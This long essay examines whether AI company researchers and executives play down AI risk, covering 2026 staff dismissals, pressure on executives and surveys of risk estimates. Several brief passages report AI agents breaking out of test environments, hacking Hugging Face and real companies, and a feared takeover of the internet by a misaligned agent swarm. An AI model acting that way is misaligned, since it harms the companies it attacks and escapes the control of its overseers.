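| Was contact with METR the reason? | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Korbak says the only reason he heard was how he communicated with METR |
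| What did Balesni do wrong? | No public details | He says he was told that he talked too much to outside safety groups; he had removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| What did Wang do wrong? | No public details | She had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, asked for its removal, opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Did their views on safety play a part? | No, and OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns | Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |

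Most of the researchers' side comes from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and from the posts that accompanied it. Korbak wrote that OpenAI put nothing in writing and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives OpenAI's reply that the violations were repeated and went beyond the evaluator work. METR declined to comment. OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not say what the three had done (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

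The researchers' account is more detailed, and former colleagues could contradict it if it were false. They also have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct as innocent. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case, but outsiders can't check the charge without them. Both accounts could be partly right. Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation had no precedent and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". In those conditions, someone could break a rule without knowing it, and a company could choose to enforce a rule against people it found troublesome. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who handled information in the same way, but nobody outside the company has it.

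In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He later said on a podcast that he had sent a safety planning document, with the sensitive parts removed, to three outside researchers for comment. He also said that OpenAI had given him a warning after he sent the board a memo saying the company's security was weak. OpenAI denied that his concerns about security had led to his dismissal.

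In 2026, the three researchers worried most about their former colleagues. They argued that if behaviour that was normal in September can end a career in October, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". In a post quoted by Forlini, Wang wrote that people who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

This chilling effect doesn't depend on who is right about the dismissals, because employees act on the risk they perceive. The employee in the earlier vesting example would forfeit $2.5 million in unvested shares if she lost her job after eighteen months. If she thinks that speaking to an outside group carries a 1% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $25,000. If three unexplained firings raise her estimate to 10%, her expected loss rises to $250,000, even if the company's real policy hasn't changed. A clear rule would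 help her more than a general assurance, because she could then speak freely about everything the rule allows. The letter asked OpenAI for such a rule, in the form of a written account of how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

It is unknown how far staff have really gone quiet, because the claim comes from three people who had just lost their jobs and nobody has published a survey of those who remain. In response to the letter, OpenAI agreed with its recommendations and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The letter's signers also say that until the week they were dismissed, they could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult outside experts, which is evidence against a long history of suppression at the company.

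### Political and legal costs for company heads

On 5 October 2026 the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and accused him of an "alarmist approach" to AI. *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno objected to Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Moreno couldn't understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings in a product that it said might kill them. He called Amodei's remarks "panic-inducing" and complained that they didn't explain how AI could defend people against the dangers.

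The letter imposed no penalty, but it reached Anthropic shortly before the planned share sale, and the company's prospectus had already warned investors about what the American government might do to it. A chief executive in that position has good reason to want support in the Senate. Moreno assessed Amodei's motives and judgment and gave little attention to whether 25% was a reasonable figure, much as the minister in Morris's model judges whether an adviser is a zealot.

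Other politicians reacted differently. After the warnings from Anthropic staff in September, one House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that Congress should "act with urgency". Whether an executive loses political support by giving a warning therefore depends on which politicians matter most to the company. The rebuke also did not silence Amodei, who was publicly pressing Congress to regulate frontier companies two months later. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

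An antitrust lawsuit is a more concrete threat. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably in public the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued the four men's companies in a federal court in California. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that subscribers get less for their money when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. The plaintiffs want to represent every paying subscriber in the country, and American law lets successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their losses, so the sums could be large.

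The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own but object to companies agreeing to do so (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* summarizes the allegation that the companies restrained competition by "publicly agreeing" to slow down. Praising a rival's essay on social media is very different from signing a contract with that rival. Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for one.

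Even a weak legal case can change what executives say. If a chief executive privately favours a slowdown and a competitor proposes one, the company's lawyers would now have grounds to tell the executive to say nothing. The public would then underestimate how many of the companies' heads want a slowdown. An executive who favours racing ahead faces no such risk under this legal theory.

Moreno and the plaintiffs used employees' words against their employers. Moreno cited Jacob Coxon's warning and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction. The complaint cites the July 2026 statement on slowing AI development, which many lab employees signed, as an early sign of collusion. Company leaders who share their employees' fears may therefore still want employees to keep quiet about them.

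### Staff who spoke openly and stayed

Many people have said alarming things and kept their jobs. Hubinger was working at Anthropic when he gave his estimate, as was Samuel Marks when he wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems. There has been no report that Anthropic punished either of them. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed the July statement, according to Korbak and colleagues, or about a third of all its signatories. Wang had coined the word "pacing" in the statement's title, but OpenAI has never cited this as a reason for dismissing her, and hundreds of others signed without any known consequence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed too. He has also said publicly that the ability to monitor models' reasoning, one of the dismissed researchers' main concerns, is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

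In a comment on Vojta Kovarik's forum essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an OpenAI researcher who posts as "leogao" wrote that "people don't really get fired for caring about xrisk" (existential risk, meaning danger to humanity's survival). Leogao set aside Aschenbrenner's case, which had "pretty complicated circumstances", and said the few incidents were hard to interpret and not far from the ordinary rate of dismissals. When another reader asked about people who act on such beliefs, leogao said that others had done as much as Aschenbrenner without losing their jobs.

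The comment was online by late November 2025, at least ten months before OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, so it can't count as evidence about them. leogao was also an OpenAI employee at the time, with the usual reasons to speak well of the company, but criticized it elsewhere in the same discussion, so the remark is less likely to have been mere loyalty. The researcher wrote that many people who are worried about existential risk refuse to join, and that those who do join often leave because of stress or because they feel sidelined. By leogao's account, the company gives promotions and resources to work that is clearly useful to it, and safety research gets far more support if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure.

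Employees who dissent may never get a promotion or enough computing power for their projects, or they may leave unhappy. Counts of dismissals don't include these harms, which are also easy to confuse with ordinary management, since every company favours work that helps it.

In an essay, Kovarik explains why a few dismissals might be enough to keep a large workforce quiet. Suppose every employee opposes a decision, but the company replaces anyone who objects. Each employee can see that if they object alone, they will lose their job and change nothing, because the replacement will comply. Staying quiet is then rational for each of them unless they can act together. Kovarik offered this as something that could happen at an AI company, without evidence that it does.

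### When do companies punish dissent?

The clearest difference is between stating an opinion and sharing company information. Hubinger's 10% estimate revealed nothing about Anthropic's models. OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Wang and Balesni over their handling of information, and Google gave the same kind of reason for dismissing Mitchell. Employers may cite confidentiality because it is the real reason, or because it is the easiest one to defend. Either way, employees learn that sharing an estimate is safer than sharing a document. Listeners lose a lot as a result, because they get estimates they can't check instead of hard evidence.

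The rule has exceptions. OpenAI's exit agreements covered opinions as well as secrets, and Gebru's and Chatterjee's disputes with Google were over papers they wanted to publish openly. Both papers criticised a technology that Google was building or promoting, which may have mattered more than whether they contained anything secret.

Employees seem to be safer when they dissent in large groups. OpenAI would find it very hard to dismiss 394 people, and none of them stood out by signing. The people who lost their jobs had mostly acted alone or in small groups. Chief executives, however, risk being sued if they join competitors in calling for a slowdown. In the antitrust plaintiffs' view, such a call is legal only if an executive makes it alone.

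Seniority offers some protection, as it did for star analysts, but it is unreliable. Amodei and Pachocki can say things that would be risky for a new recruit, yet Gebru and Mitchell led a team and that didn't protect them. Balesni says he was coordinating with board members and top executives, and believed he had senior support. Support from a powerful ally may matter more than a title, but the ally can withdraw it.

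Speaking inside the company looks safer than speaking outside it. The dismissed OpenAI researchers say they could disagree openly inside the company until the week they lost their jobs. Korbak and Balesni say the company objected to how they dealt with outside groups, while Wang says it cited her access to an executive's email. Aschenbrenner's account suggests that internal dissent can be risky too, since he says he received a warning for a memo to OpenAI's own board.

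The evidence for all of this is thin. The dismissals and disputed departures described here involve seven people at two companies over six years, and in every case the employer denies punishing dissent or says it had another reason. Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of seniority, secrecy and acting alone, especially when the same person was often junior, isolated and accused of a leak. There is also no count of the people at each company who said similar things and came to no harm, which is needed to estimate how dangerous dissent is.

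The cases that became public are also likely to be unusual. A threat that deters everyone leads to no dismissals or lawsuits. Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back anyone's vested equity may be true, and we would expect it to be if nearly everyone signed the agreement and kept to it. Until Kokotajlo refused to sign, outsiders saw only that people left OpenAI and said little about it.

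## Do AI researchers believe something other than what they say in public?

For years, the frankest accounts of what AI companies' staff thought about the dangers came from people who had left. In September 2026, a departing researcher claimed that many senior people who had stayed were more frightened than they let on. Several of his former colleagues then responded in public.

### Coxon's claim about his colleagues

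On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately".

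Coxon's claim is an allegation of understatement in the strict sense because it compares what the same people say to two audiences, which hardly any other evidence does. But he named nobody and quoted no private remark. He also hadn't been at Anthropic long. Accounts range from six weeks to four months, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). And he may have been describing a difference in tone. A researcher who tells friends "I'm terrified" and tells a reporter "the risk is serious" may mean the same probability both times. The reporter's readers are still misled if they take "serious" to mean 1% and the researcher means 15%.

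Coxon wrote that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in TechSpot). He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If he was right, an Anthropic researcher who says nothing about extinction is probably understating their worry, while an OpenAI researcher who says nothing may not be worried. But he was describing many OpenAI staff, not all of them, and hundreds had signed the July statement on slowing AI development.

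He did not claim to have uncovered wrongdoing. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead companies to "skip steps in the oversight process". He argued that the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

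His fear of AI also predated his career. At school he had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of a rogue AI. What he saw at the companies may have strengthened that fear, but he reported what other people believed, not a secret test result that would let outsiders update their own estimates as the researcher with the alarm did.

### What his colleagues confirmed

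Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied within a day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks wrote in a post that AI could cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, in the next few years, and that concern rises with seniority.

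Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke out, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and paddo describes two members of OpenAI's safety staff who wrote, in a personal capacity, that the labs should slow down. In its official statement to CBS, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company gave a much calmer impression that week than its own researchers did.

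The replies confirmed less than many readers assumed. Hubinger and Marks agreed that people at AI companies believe the technology could kill everyone. Neither said that he or his colleagues had been softening their words for the press. Benton's reply, "broadly accurate", comes closer to endorsing that claim, but it is too vague to be much evidence.

The dates also differ. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, a little over three years away, while Hubinger's estimate ran until about 2036. Even paddo, who quotes Hubinger correctly, shortens the period to "this decade" in a summary. Hubinger gave a 10% chance of extinction by about 2036, which is considerably less alarming than a 10% chance by 2030.

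### A hidden belief, or one the public hadn't noticed?

Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, the process Kuran described in which each person who speaks makes it safer for the next. Paddo agrees and argues that the resignation became such a big story because people still working at the labs confirmed it.

Lichtenberg instead attributes the attention Coxon's resignation received to a change in public opinion. By his count, it was at least the fifth notable safety-related departure or mass statement from the leading labs since 2023. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. The earlier warnings reached a public that was mostly astonished by AI or indifferent to it. By September 2026 Americans had turned against the industry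 for other reasons, and polls found that at least 71% opposed having a data centre built near them.

Lichtenberg also uses the term "availability cascade", from Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This can happen whether the claim is true or false. Someone who sees a warning 50 times in a week has not received 50 independent pieces of evidence for it.

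In a preference cascade, people say something they used to conceal, whereas in an availability cascade they may only be repeating themselves to a larger audience. The speakers' earlier statements should show which kind of cascade happened.

Prominent people in AI had already said publicly that they feared it could be catastrophic. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Axios notes that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%. Hubinger had published an essay in November 2025 titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

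People leaving AI companies had often given such warnings, but it was rare for a head of alignment research at a leading company to give a probability of extinction within a decade and admit in the same post that his employer had no plan. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation.

In this episode, the public seems mainly to have missed a belief that insiders had stated for years. Coxon's narrower charge, that people tone down their language for the press, could still be true. Hubinger's 2025 essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read but few other people do. A researcher can be frank there and bland in a newspaper without keeping a secret, but the newspaper's readers will still underestimate how worried that researcher is.

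### What surveys of researchers have found

Statements from a few outspoken people don't show how common their views are. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, ran an earlier version in 2022. Of the people it contacted, all of whom had published at two leading conferences, 738 responded, or about 17%. Nolan reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI. The medians were the same a year later, even though respondents now expected machines to be able to do every task thirteen years sooner than the 2022 forecast. Either they didn't think faster progress made AI more dangerous, or many of them had picked a round number to mean "unlikely but possible".

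A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that roughly 40% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Hubinger's figure looks ordinary beside these answers, and Nolan calls it close to the survey's 10%, but it covers only literal extinction within ten years. The questions behind those two medians had no deadline and also counted permanent loss of power, so Hubinger's figure implies a much higher estimate on the survey's terms.

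*Why do Experts Disagree* asked about opinions instead of probabilities. Its author, Severin Field, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many evidently thought the danger deserved attention but that other people exaggerated it.

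Industry staff, who might be expected to know most, were the least worried group. But the published averages imply that just fourteen people from industry and seven safety researchers answered those questions. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. "Industry" meant any company, so the fourteen may not have included anyone from a frontier lab. With groups this small, a few different respondents could have reversed the order of industry and academia, but they probably wouldn't have closed the large gap between those two groups and the safety researchers.

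In 2026, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 researchers to assess 24 risks from AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the respondents gave a 12% chance that dangerous capabilities in AI systems would cause a catastrophe by 2030 even with efforts to reduce the risk, and a chance above 20% without those efforts. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so a respondent could give a high figure while expecting nothing worse than a similarly costly cyberattack.

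The highest estimates came from people who work on the problem full time. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on existential risk surveyed the leaders and researchers due to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. At least one respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and thought that losing control was much more likely. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025.

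The table sets these estimates beside Hubinger's.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 738 published AI researchers, 2022 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
| 2,778 published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
| 272 researchers, 2026 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 12% |
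| 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Over 10% |

Apart from the two AI Impacts surveys, no two rows show different people's answers to the same question. The people at the February meeting came because they had already decided that the risk was serious, so the last column doesn't establish that people become more worried the closer they are to the subject, though that may be true.

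No published poll appears to ask staff at frontier companies for their probabilities. The nearest substitute is journalists' accounts of private conversations. Axios' reporters said they had spoken with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, and that these people "sounded increasingly spooked". They had also asked almost every AI leader they met which risk worried them most, and nearly all privately named a pathogen made with AI's help. Five of the industry's leaders, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had just signed a public letter about that danger, so on this question the private answers added little to the public ones. Axios describes the difference as one of manner, writing that AI's builders say these things privately and "in more careful ways, publicly".

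### Doubts about what AI can do

If AI company staff hide anything that is bad for business, they probably hide doubts about progress as well as fears about safety. Surveys from early 2025 found that many AI researchers in general had such doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report published in March 2025. About three-quarters thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

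Field's respondents were nearly as sceptical. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On the five-point scale, industry respondents averaged 2.29, about the same as academics (2.40) and well below safety researchers (3.57). The safety researchers, who were the most confident that existing methods could produce AGI, were also the most afraid of AI, as one would expect if doubt about progress is a common reason for not being afraid.

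At the time, the contrast between these answers and the companies' confident forecasts looked like evidence of hype. Progress since then has been closer to the companies' forecasts. Nolan reports that in September 2026 OpenAI told journalists that one of its models had made a mathematical breakthrough, and that the company had begun training a significantly more powerful model than any it had released. That same month, Marks pointed to models from several developers that had broken out of test environments and hacked into real companies. Sceptics can argue that the labs went beyond "existing methods" by adding new training techniques, since the phrase is vague. But someone who said in early 2025 that AI research of this quality was far off has had to revise that view.

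The sceptics said what they thought, but progress went faster than they expected. In hindsight, company staff who had seen unreleased models had good reason to be more confident than academics, so their public optimism was probably sincere more often than it seemed.

Coxon's testimony suggests the same thing. He had given up his unvested Anthropic shares and was condemning the company, but he agreed with it about how powerful the technology was. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Progress is not slowing." He wasn't a neutral witness, because he still owned OpenAI shares and a warning is more persuasive if the technology is powerful. But he had just spent three years in pretraining, so he was well placed to know whether many of his colleagues privately thought that progress was stalling.

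None of these surveys would detect smaller doubts. An engineer may be certain that AGI is coming but privately think the next product is unreliable or costs too much to run. That engineer would answer every question about AGI honestly, and customers would still not hear about the product doubts that matter to them.

### Who joins, who rises and who leaves

People choose where to work partly because of what they believe, so the views of a company's staff can differ from those of outsiders even if nobody is pressured to conform. Someone convinced that present methods are a dead end is unlikely to join a company spending billions on them, and people convinced that those methods will kill everyone may also refuse to join, as the OpenAI researcher leogao said many do. The people left to hire would sincerely believe that progress will be rapid and that the danger is either manageable or better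 faced from inside a company.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their new company as the more safety-minded one. This may explain much of why Marks finds that concern rises with seniority. The earliest employees joined a small company devoted to safety, but by the time recent recruits arrived, it was one of the most valuable companies in the world. Suppose a company starts with 100 people who put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and later hires 900 who put it at 5%. The average estimate falls from 20% to 6.5%, and the senior employees' estimate is four times the junior employees', even though everyone is telling the truth.

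Marks's remark has other possible explanations. Senior staff may see more of the alarming evidence. They may also find it easier to speak up, in which case some junior staff are as worried as their bosses but keep it to themselves. At a company whose leaders are worried, ambitious people might claim to be more worried than they are. Marks was reporting his impression of his colleagues, which depends on what they are willing to tell a team leader.

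When worried employees leave, the average risk estimate among staff falls further. In a company of 1,000 people where 200 put the risk at 30% and 800 put it at 5%, the average is 10%. If half of the worried people leave, the average among those who remain drops to 7.8%, though nobody has changed their mind. The 100 who left are now free to give interviews. An outsider who compares their statements with those of the remaining staff may conclude that the company is stopping its staff from speaking openly, when the two groups actually believe different things.

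The size of this effect is unknown, because nobody has tracked the views of the people who join and leave. Safety-minded employees also leave for different reasons. When Sharma resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but also that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises" besides AI. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Some worried people only change employers. Leike, for example, went from OpenAI to Anthropic within weeks, which would have slightly lowered the average level of worry among OpenAI's staff and raised it among Anthropic's.

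Coxon's account is consistent with both selection and silence. He says many people at OpenAI had never absorbed the danger, as selection would produce, while executives and senior researchers were more afraid than they said in public. No survey so far has measured how much each contributes.

### Why surveys can't measure one person's gap

People understate a risk when they say it is lower than they believe, but the surveys here compare different people. Suppose academics believe the risk is 5% and say so, while lab staff believe it is 20% and say 5% in public. A survey of academics would match the staff's public statements, and the labs would look honest. If the staff instead said 20%, as they believe, the same survey would make them look alarmist.

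A confidential survey of lab staff would be better, but comparing its average with the average public statement could still mislead, because the employees who speak in public may not be typical. Suppose that 1,000 employees privately put the risk at 8% on average, and that the 50 who speak in public say 15% on average. Those 50 would seem to be exaggerating even if they were accurately reporting what they believe. The distortion would come from the silence of the other 950, who are less worried on average. The opposite can happen at a company where only optimists volunteer for interviews.

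Comparing what people say before and after they change jobs may not show whether they had been holding back, because their beliefs may have changed too. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks, and his public warnings became much stronger. But Lichtenberg notes that Hinton also told The New York Times he had recently changed his mind. He had thought that general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner. Because he became freer to speak at about the same time as his beliefs changed, an observer can't tell how much each contributed to the change in his message.

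A researcher could directly measure the gap between what employees say in confidence and what they say in public only by matching each employee's confidential answer with the same employee's public one. That requires knowing who gave each confidential answer, so employees who worry about being identified would have a good reason to repeat their public answer.

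## Do the heads of AI companies play risk down, or play it up?

Chief executives leave a longer public record than their staff. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have talked about AI's dangers to senators, customers, investors and podcast hosts for years, so outsiders can compare what each man has told different audiences at different times. A lawsuit has also made public some of the messages between OpenAI's founders.

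### Sam Altman, 2015 to 2025

Altman gave his bluntest warning before he had an AI company to protect. In two blog posts from early 2015, which the forum page *Linkpost* reprints in full, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity," though he thought it was probably still decades away. He asked governments to regulate it, for instance by requiring a person to approve each round of self-improvement.

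In May 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for licensing and for tests before companies release powerful models, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing shows that Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 sentence back to him and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman did not dispute this and talked about employment. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, objected that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed a plainer warning than he had given the senators, the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, as Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*.

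Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing on winning the AI race. Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 testimony. According to the transcript on Coconote, a questioner asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's would be, and Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous". The question was loaded, and someone who supported light licensing of a few very powerful models could have given the same answer. But Altman had himself proposed licensing two years earlier, and he now wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

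In June Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that living through the arrival of superintelligence would probably feel "impressive but manageable". In July he told the podcaster Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*. He made these two statements and his remarks to senators within eleven weeks, so he had little time to change his mind. The three statements don't strictly contradict one another, since someone can be unsure what will happen and still expect to manage. Even the June essay gave solving the alignment problem as the first step on the best path forward, so a careful reader could see that he thought it was unsolved. But the senators heard the least about his doubts, even though they could have acted on them.

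The longer shift from 2023 to 2025 is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* includes a guess that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes" of a new administration. He may also have become less worried because hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT without a disaster. That is some evidence that current models are safe, but very little evidence that the superhuman ones he wrote about in 2015 would be.

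### Altman after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast that the break-in was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally" and that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development". Forkast contrasts this with 2023, when he dismissed an open letter calling for a pause. He objected then that the letter lacked technical nuance about "where we need the pause", so he hadn't ruled one out. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

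In early September he was promoting a new model, Astra, to several audiences. He told Axios that the next models would be "sobering for everybody", then added, "I don't want to go too doomer here." On stage with the American commerce secretary, he called his company "the pragmatic centrists". At a preview for VIP customers, he said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". These remarks could all come from a belief that the model is extremely powerful, but he talked about the danger to the reporter and about what the model could do to the customers.

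On 11 September, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other labs (summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026). Four days later he said much the same in public, telling Fortune that safety, not business pressure, must determine the company's pace. This suggests he wasn't hiding a different view, although anyone who addresses the staff of a large company must expect leaks.

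Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Less than two weeks later, now pushing back against Anthropic's call for slower development, he said that people who want AI must accept "some bad things" (Wheatley, 2026). He was referring to misuse, scams and hacks, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026). Most people wouldn't call these catastrophic, so the second statement doesn't necessarily reverse the first.

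### Dario Amodei's estimates

Altman thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading drafts of his 2015 posts, and Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents the following year. In 2023 Amodei told a podcast that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation might be 10% to 25%. In a 2025 interview with Axios, he gave the 25% estimate that later angered Senator Bernie Moreno. Anthropic grew enormously between the two interviews, but his estimate stayed within the same range.

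Amodei's tone has varied more than his numbers. In a January 2026 essay, he warned that governments, companies and the public were badly underestimating the danger, but he also distanced himself from "doomerism", as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused him of "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly" in order to look reasonable. If that is fair, Amodei was warning the public while making stronger warnings less respectable.

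In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Amodei called for a slowdown for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so the extra time would have been wasted. His explanation for changing his mind is coherent and rests on events that other people can check.

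By the end of November, Amodei was describing the risk differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and said that with the right choices people could make the risks "very small". He had received Moreno's letter eight weeks earlier, and Anthropic had since sold shares to the public. Amodei says he formed this view of the risks years ago, and it is compatible with his old estimate. Suppose he thinks the chance of disaster is 5% if the industry is careful and 45% if it isn't, and that both are equally likely. His overall estimate would be 25%, and he could still truthfully say that good choices would make the risk small. An investor who hears only the second statement will be less worried than Amodei is.

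Amodei's actions may reveal more than his descriptions of the danger. He announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. In a scathing response, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström assumes for argument's sake that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a decisive level of ability. On that assumption, six waits of 14 days would delay reaching that level by only twelve weeks.

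Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. That probably costs the company more than the 14-day wait, but the delay still looks small compared with a 25% chance of disaster. Amodei could answer that a company that waits alone falls behind less careful rivals, which is why he wants a law. Someone who privately thought the danger was slight might do the same, so these delays don't prove what he believes.

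### Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg

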